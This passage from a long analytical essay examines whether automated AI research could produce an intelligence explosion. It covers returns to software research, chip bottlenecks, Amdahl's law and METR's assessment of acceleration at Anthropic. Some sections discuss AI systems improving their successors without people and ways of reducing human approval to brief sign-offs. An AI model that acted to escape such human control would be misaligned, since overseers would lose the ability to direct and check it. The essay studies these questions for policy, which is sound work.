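| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
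| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, and most of the ranges extend to both sides of it. The table has fewer independent measurements than rows because, according to Davidson and Houlden, both Forethought papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarizes the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho as finding that returns could be high enough for an explosion, but on imperfect evidence that differed from field to field.

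The least certain input is the rate of past software progress, on which Tadepalli's sources differ about tenfold. The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The gain that did not depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year. If that were the only progress a project with a fixed stock of chips could make, r would be about 0.1 and the feedback would hardly matter.

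Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, with inputs drawn at random from the published ranges, to see how much this uncertainty matters. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from a period when people did the research. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. An explosion in the model also depends on how fast AI takes over the tasks that still need people. At the central estimate, lowering the returns by only 6% would rule out an explosion in the model.

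### How fast and how far?

Eth and Davidson argue that software improvements might be enough to make AI dramatically more capable on existing chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Based on past rates of improvement, they argue that the feedback between better software and more capable AI could overcome diminishing returns. They were answering skeptics who thought hardware would limit progress because AI systems could not build better chips fast enough.

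Davidson and Houlden also modeled how large such an explosion would be. Besides r, their model includes the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, and the distance between today's software and the best physically possible. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

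A year of progress in these forecasts means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, from both better software and more chips, but software alone has to deliver it. Lermen estimates that chips and software together have doubled the effective computing available to AI companies about every 3.7 months. At that rate, three years of progress is about ten doublings, the same number as in the worked example. If the first doubling takes one month, a project would finish all ten within a year at r = 1.2 and narrowly fail to at r = 0.8.

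The value of r makes far more difference over ten years of progress, which is about 32 doublings. The same project would need about 13 months at r = 1.2, but nine and a half years at r = 0.8. So whether research explodes matters more for gaining a lead of decades than for gaining one of a few years.

The physical limits of software matter at least as much for the larger lead. If software can improve only another thousandfold, progress stops after ten doublings, whatever r is. Davidson and Houlden estimated the limits mostly by asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the guesses. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two called these figures "especially speculative" and agreed that the paper's range was too narrow. A wider range would put more probability on very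 dramatic explosions, and presumably on early stops as well.

Developers also need months to train a large system from scratch, which doesn't fit easily with doublings that take 16 days. Eth and Davidson concluded that workarounds were possible. One candidate is shorter training runs, since better software makes training faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay separately from the strength of the feedback, and measures it as the whole time between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. A project could have r well above 1 and still accelerate slowly if that delay were long, which would give a rival more time to notice.

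### A fixed supply of chips

The main objection is that researchers need to run experiments. Testing an idea for a better training method takes computing power, which more thinking may not be able to replace. In the growth equation, R measures only labor, so a million AI researchers count as a million even if they are all waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu model research effort as depending on both labor and computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a project short of chips can compensate with cleverer researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

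If labor and chips are complements, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on R. Suppose σ is 0.5, labor and chips have equal weight, and each starts at 1, so that R also starts at 1. Ten times the labor then raises R to about 1.8, and a million times the labor raises it to just under 2. If λ is 0.6, the growth rate rises by at most about half. After that, R no longer increases with A, so g is proportional to A^(−β) and each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

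Under these conditions an explosion would require β to be below zero, meaning ideas would get *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI, which they find fairly implausible. In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, chips don't cap growth, but they raise the value of r needed for an explosion. If computing carries half the weight, r has to exceed 2.

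The ceiling can still be high. If chips carry a tenth of the weight in the same example, R can rise almost tenfold and the growth rate almost fourfold. Software could then make almost four years of progress in the first year, before new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed. That would be close to an explosion, although an actual explosion would remain impossible. The height of the ceiling therefore matters for deterrence as well as its existence, but nobody has measured it.

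Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace people with chips should shift strongly toward chips. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes chips and staff strong substitutes.

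They then changed one assumption, counting *near-frontier experiments* (trials close to the size of the largest models) instead of raw computing, because informative experiments may have to grow as the leading models do. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates conflict because the price of computing fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

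The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio does no harm if it is wrong by the same factor every year, but such a large disagreement is a reason for doubt. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing costs differently, their first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell whether the true value is above or below it.

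A fixed supply of chips might limit how many experiments automated researchers can run. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more and more experiments, and progress might keep accelerating. But Whitfill and Wu noted a few months later that better algorithms don't increase the number of *near-frontier* experiments, because they improve the frontier models by as much as they improve the experiments. Eth and Davidson's reply works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Better AI researchers might also be better at predicting large results from small trials, or at choosing which trials to run, and either skill would let them learn more from the same chips.

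Gundlach's finding raises a similar difficulty. If most past improvements depended on ever larger training runs, they may not continue on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were planning to scale up. A project that knew it would get no more chips might look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do.

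The stock of chips may not stay fixed for long, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek built such loops into a general model in 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the model replaces r with a table of numbers. Each entry shows how strongly one input, such as algorithms, training chips or data, speeds up the growth of another. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how much the inputs amplify one another overall, is above 1.

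Loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues work out, the loops' contributions add up, so if software research contributed 0.8 and spending on chips and data contributed 0.3, the total of 1.1 would exceed the threshold. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop because companies have to earn or raise money and then build data centers.

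### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close today's AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They multiply three effects: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise AI capabilities, and how much the more capable AI adds to research effort. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing.

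For the first link they assume a value of about 1, meaning that doubling research inputs roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Each doubling of the computing used for training has added about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort again, or about 15% more effort per point.

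The estimate for the third link is a rough calculation because there was almost no direct evidence. When Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. About 16 index points later, Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is an average of 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a reported gain of more than ninefold.

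Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but appears to be strengthening. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation also concerns research that people still direct, and the third link could be much stronger once no step depends on a person.

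An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives some reason to doubt that more AI labor will be enough. Its researchers had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% of extra speed. The result comes from one kind of task and a single agent run, so it can't establish a general rule, but it is what we would expect if AI researchers soon exhaust the easy ideas.

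AI may also accelerate some parts of research but not others, which Cunningham and colleagues think would produce growth spurts. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each account for half the computing cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. The spurt would then stop until somebody improved the other process.

A related possibility is that AI starts improving faster only at work whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing code or solving mathematical problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster improvement at all kinds of work. Algorithms could then improve very quickly while AI got better at most other work at about the usual pace. A rival watching only the algorithms would overestimate the lead.

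## Why would full automation differ from a large partial speedup?

When AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits how much faster the whole can go. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of the whole job as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. The formula explains why proponents of deterrence care so much about the last few tasks people do, but it only partly supports the idea that full automation differs in kind from a large speedup.

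### The last few percent

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI takes over 80 of them. If AI works at 100 times human speed, as in the example from *Superintelligence Strategy*, it finishes its part in 48 minutes. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 20.8 hours and is only about 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster.

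| Share of the work AI does (f) | Speedup if s = 100 | Highest possible speedup, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |

Automating the last 5% of the work raises the project's speed from 16.8 to 100 times the original, and automating the final 1% alone doubles it. When AI does 99% of the work (f = 0.99), it finishes 99 hours of work in about an hour. A person then spends an hour on the remaining 1%, so that 1% takes about half of the project's time.

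Doubling the speed is still a difference of degree, but the gap becomes much larger if AI itself keeps getting faster. If s rises from 100 to 10,000, a project that is 99% automated goes from 50 to 99 times its original speed, while a fully automated one goes from 100 to 10,000 times. Only the first project has a ceiling, which is the best basis for calling the difference one of kind. But the ceiling matters only if s keeps rising, for instance because each generation of AI makes the next one faster.

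The last few percent may also be the hardest to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitized scientific papers, which AI may not be able to do for some time. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, interviewed people about self-improving AI, and some thought it would need a breakthrough in creativity or "taste". They disagreed about whether ideas that change a field differ in degree or in kind from what models already produce. If they differ in kind, f could stay just below 1 for years. But predictions about which jobs are safe have a poor record. The Hindustan Times article notes that designing new algorithms seemed to be one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it.

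### Three claims about full automation

Proponents tend to run together three claims about what happens when AI takes over the research:

- People no longer set the pace.
- Research labor grows with chips and software instead of with hiring.
- The output of the research becomes an input to more research.

When engineers use AI to build AI, the output of one round already becomes an input to the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that older technologies have similar feedback loops, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Full automation would differ by removing the human contribution to each round. It might even remove people from deciding what counts as an improvement. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so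 terrifying?* (2026) that each new AI could refine the definition of "better".

Before automation is complete, adding chips can increase research labor only on the tasks that AI can do. A company that had automated coding but not the choice of experiments could add a million copies of its AI programmer without increasing its capacity to choose experiments. The growth equation behind r, the returns to software research, assumes that AI does all the research tasks. Each software improvement increases the supply of every kind of research labor only if that assumption holds.

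The claim about pace has a weaker and a stronger form. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, makes the weaker claim in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says that research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. That is true at every level of automation. The stronger claim is that people do not limit the pace at all, which requires full automation. Under Amdahl's law, a project in which people do even 1% of the work can't go more than 100 times as fast. Whether full automation differs in kind from a large partial speedup therefore depends mostly on the claim about pace, and on whether a company can get around the law without removing people completely.

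### Working around the people who remain

Amdahl's law assumes that AI work stops while a person works. A company can often avoid this by running several projects at once, so that AI works on one while a person makes decisions about another. At f = 0.99, each project needs about an hour of AI time and an hour of human time. Overlapping the work lets the company finish a project every hour instead of every two, which raises the speedup from 50 to 100. Hiring more people to make the decisions could raise it further, as long as the projects don't depend on each other's results.

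A company can also reduce the human tasks to brief approvals. If someone has to approve each experiment, the human work grows with the number of experiments and the ceiling stays where it was. But if managers approve the whole week's plan in a four-hour meeting every Monday, the meeting takes the same time however much research the plan contains. At a tenfold speedup, each plan covers ten weeks of work at the old pace, and at a hundredfold speedup it covers almost two years. The human share of the work shrinks as research speeds up, so people no longer impose a fixed ceiling, although AI systems still need their permission every week. The managers presumably understand less of what they approve as the plans grow.

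The *generation time*, which is the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, determines how much a regular approval slows things down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the concept to separate two kinds of growth that economists' models tend to treat as one. In the first, capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. In the second, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite, which can happen even if every generation takes equally long.

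Ord discusses a model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computer chips in two years. They then run on the faster chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If a person must also take a week to review and approve each round, speed never becomes infinite, because no round can take less than a week. But after about four years, the chips would still be doubling in speed almost every week.

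The model isn't a forecast, because it leaves out physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. But it does show that a human step can rule out the most extreme growth and still leave growth too fast to manage. Training and testing a new AI model also take time, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. If training takes two months and approval takes a day, a company that eliminated the approval would gain almost no speed. A rival government that treated this as a cause for sabotage would be reacting to a change in who controls the research.

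### Essential tasks in economics

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. In the best-known model, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automation spreads across a range of tasks, all of which the economy needs. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, notes that growth in this model can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, because of the Baumol effect. As machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks they can't improve take up a growing share of total cost and hold back everything else. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasize full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

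Charles Jones has since developed the point under the name "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of such links have been automated, so the large gains will be delayed. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They think automation has helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Even so, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey cites their projections that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

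Those figures describe an economy that includes nursing, farming and construction. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the share that needs people could fall much faster. Tadepalli therefore applies the model of Aghion and his co-authors to AI research alone. The symbol σ, which earlier measured how easily chips and labor replace each other, here measures how far extra work on one research task can make up for too little work on another. If AI had unlimited labor for its own tasks, total research could reach at most

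(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone. At σ = 0, when nothing can make up for a missing task, this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is the square of that number, so it rises from 20 to 400 when AI does 95% of the tasks, and from 100 to 10,000 at 99%. Running many more experiments can then partly compensate for having little time to choose among them.

This weakens the case that the last few percent matter most. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the AI systems supply 100 times as much labor as the staff. With 95% of the tasks automated, the model gives 87 times the research that the staff could do alone, and with full automation it gives 101 times. Automating the last 5% therefore increases research by about a sixth, whereas under Amdahl's law with s = 100 it made research six times as fast. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, taken from a model of automation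 across the economy, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. We would learn more about the importance of full automation from better measurements of σ for AI research than from any definition of full automation.

In Tadepalli's version, research can explode even though automation is never complete. AI keeps taking over tasks, so the share that only people can do keeps shrinking and the ceiling keeps rising. For an explosion, r has to be above 1 and the human share has to shrink fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the values used earlier for an explosive case (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency would have to remove at least 25% of the work that still needs people. At σ = 0, it would have to remove about 44%. In the growth model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can also become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation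 advances quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates that the human share is shrinking more than three times as fast as it would need to, and this condition held in 85% of the simulation runs. The estimate starts from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work that remains for people.

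The calculation assumes that AI will take over the longest tasks last. That seems reasonable for programming, but approving a training run might take ten minutes and still require a person under company rules or the law, even if an AI could complete a year-long project. If most of the last human tasks are like this, data on task length are little help in predicting how soon they will disappear.

### Weak and strong recursion

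In his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of self-improvement. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Ball's examples include ironworkers who used iron to make more iron, and railroads that carried the materials for new track. In *strong recursion*, a technology can plan and carry out its successor's development by itself. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. People don't do it either, since each generation adds to what the next one knows but doesn't design better brains for its children.

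Ball was responding to a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He asked who specified the tasks, and argued that if human researchers chose them to serve goals set by executives, the finding was evidence of weak recursion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also look for signs of autonomy and report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

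Strong recursion is close to the 2025 definition of an intelligence recursion, so it would give governments roughly the same trigger. Ball wants laws and norms worldwide to keep people in control of AI development, "not just in name but in actual fact". He opposes a ban on weak recursion and instead favors measures such as placing outside evaluators in the companies, audits and better security. A threat to sabotage weak recursion would be hard to justify, because every leading AI company would already be a target.

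But Hyperdimensional also warns that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the following year or so than anyone has yet seen. A rival that fell years behind would be no safer just because people at the leading company had chosen the experiments. Ball's distinction between research that people control and research that they don't works well for someone who worries about losing control of AI, but less well for someone who worries about a decisive lead, because it can permit a very fast project.

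The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has begun a project on where to draw such lines, the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, with an initial grant of $875,000. The institute observes that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The project is meant to produce risk thresholds that people can act on, along with procedures for escalating the response. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's research on AI security, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

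This approach implies several triggers with responses of increasing severity. A government might demand an inspection when a rival's AI systems start choosing experiments, and threaten sabotage only if they also start choosing the research direction. Graded triggers would suit a gradual process better than a single line would. But they would also give governments more lines to disagree about, and two states with different ideas of routine development could each sincerely believe that the other had crossed one.

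### Approaching the limit in small steps

A state could also approach full automation without giving its rivals a good enough reason to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares this to the "salami slicing" that strategists worry about in Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. It argues that the speedup from AI will rise smoothly as models improve, which makes it hard to say at any point that a rival has crossed the line. Under Amdahl's law, if automated tasks run 100 times faster (s = 100), going from 99% to 99.1% automation makes research about 5% faster. Few governments would attack a data center over a 5% speedup, but a series of such steps would eventually double the speed. A project could also stop just short of full automation by keeping one person to sign off on its plans.

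Research can still accelerate steeply when full automation approaches gradually. Suppose people do 20% of the work at the start of a year, and their share halves every three months. With s = 100, the speedup goes from 4.8 to 9.2, 16.8, 29 and 45. If AI also becomes ten times as fast during the year, the speedup ends at 74. The speed never jumps, and people still do more than 1% of the work at the end. If each halving took two years, the same changes would take eight years, and rivals would have much more time to catch up.

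The long-run direction of growth can also change without a visible break. In the example with σ = 0.5, progress eventually slows if each doubling of software efficiency removes 20% of the remaining human work, and eventually speeds up if it removes 30%. Progress doesn't change abruptly at the 25% threshold, and the researchers themselves might not know which side of it they were on.

A government that fears being left behind would need to know how quickly AI is replacing people in the research. A threat is much easier to define if it applies only once no people are left, but a rival could then achieve most of the speedup before the threat applied.

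## How far has the automation of AI research gone?

No AI company has announced that it runs its research without people, but AI now does much of the work at the leading ones. At Anthropic, where the public evidence is best, overall progress is probably about twice as fast as it was a year or two ago. That figure describes the pace of progress, not the share of the work that AI does or how quickly people finish individual tasks with its help. A rival government worried about a growing lead needs to know the pace, but this is the hardest of the three for outsiders to measure because most of the data are inside the companies.

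### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also let them see scores for unreleased models, according to extracts quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

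METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed its uncertainty and said it would not be surprised if the true multiplier were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR analyzed the data in other reasonable ways and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

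Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the earlier figure of 1.7, from the technical document for the released model Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that the internal models rule out that reading.

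METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain too. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

AI has mostly contributed to AI research by assisting people. METR reports that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". In the work METR could examine, Anthropic was therefore not running an intelligence recursion.

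### The missing evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table listing the evidence it had seen but could not describe.

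Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was studying. This argument is reasonable, and it will apply even more strongly to later reports, because a company has more reason to hide evidence that it has accelerated its research as it learns more about how to do so.

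Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public was given a conclusion without the evidence for it. He compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

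The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds for accelerated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November report, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

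According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, gave an estimate of at least 1.5. That was compatible with a doubling, but the card did not claim one. McCandlish said in November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of the pace and of where it stood against its policy.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 10, five days after METR's report, the company amended its registration statement to offer them at $70 to $78 each. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the October version of the filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose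 to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

METR found that the public August report "overall understates" Anthropic's acceleration, even though a company with that plan has an obvious reason to exaggerate it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic may have been cautious about an uncertain number, or reluctant to announce that it was near a threshold in its own policy. Either way, we can't correct its figures by assuming that it always wants to exaggerate them.

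### Could something else explain the doubling?

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it grew no faster than before. It still grew, and presumably contributed to progress both before and after October 2025. But AI assistants also need chips to run on, so a company that gives its researchers ten times as many assistants needs more hardware, even if it trains its models on the same schedule. Even if AI caused the acceleration, Anthropic might not have achieved it with a fixed stock of chips.

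The two explanations may be harder to separate next year. Anthropic's amended filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. If that spending makes training compute grow faster, a further acceleration will have at least two plausible causes.

A new training method could also produce a similar jump. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability over time and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that approach when AI was contributing much less to research. If Anthropic's staff made a comparable discovery in late 2025, it would look the same in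 the index as help from AI.

The estimate also depends on the comparison period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 overstates the acceleration at Anthropic.

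The index also favors tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress may be unusually fast. But METR also lists reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Informed observers had expected a smaller speedup. In May 2026 Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR would have found a large acceleration surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing. Most of the project's staff now accept the estimate of about 2, though they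 still have some disagreements.

These skeptics changed their minds, which suggests that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence. But a reader relying only on the published evidence can be fairly confident that there has been some acceleration, and much less confident that it amounts to a doubling.

### Why most of the code can mean little of the progress

Figures for AI's share of the work are more dramatic than METR's estimate of the pace. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

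AI's share of the code can rise because AI produces extra code. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day, and AI then adds 400 lines of tests and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the people are doing the same work as before. The team gains only whatever the extra 400 lines are worth.

Even when AI takes over work that people used to do, much of the benefit disappears between the code and the progress. Take an invented researcher who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on coding:

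1. AI makes the coding ten times as fast, so it takes one hour. The week's work now takes 31 hours, and the researcher gets about 29% more done.
2. Extra research effort has diminishing returns. If λ is 0.6 in the growth equation, 29% more effort makes software improve about 17% faster.
3. Software is only part of AI progress. If it accounts for half and additional chips for the other half, overall progress speeds up by about 8%.

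AI could have gone from writing almost none of this researcher's code to writing nearly all of it without noticeably changing the pace of the research. The effect on pace would be even smaller if the extra experiments had to wait for chips.

### How much faster do the researchers work?

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more research the eightfold rise in code represents. Coding is only part of the job, so research output need not have risen as much as code. Under every model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). He presented this conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

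He reasons backward from the quantity of code. If researchers used to spend half their time on other tasks, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and nobody writes code without a use for it, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code, as a commenter on Kwa's post pointed out. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Extra code may replace some of the other work, as when running more experiments reduces the need to choose among them carefully. In a standard model that allows this, with half the time still going to coding, total output rises about 2.8-fold. Or much of the new code may not be worth much, in which case the true gain could be far smaller.

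Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

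If the employees were right and the overall pace only doubled, each doubling of research labor would raise the pace by only about 21%. *Superintelligence Strategy* implies almost exactly the same return in its example of a million AI researchers achieving a tenfold speedup. The match is probably a coincidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already warned that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4- to 2-fold, though METR doubted even those estimates.

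### What the companies count

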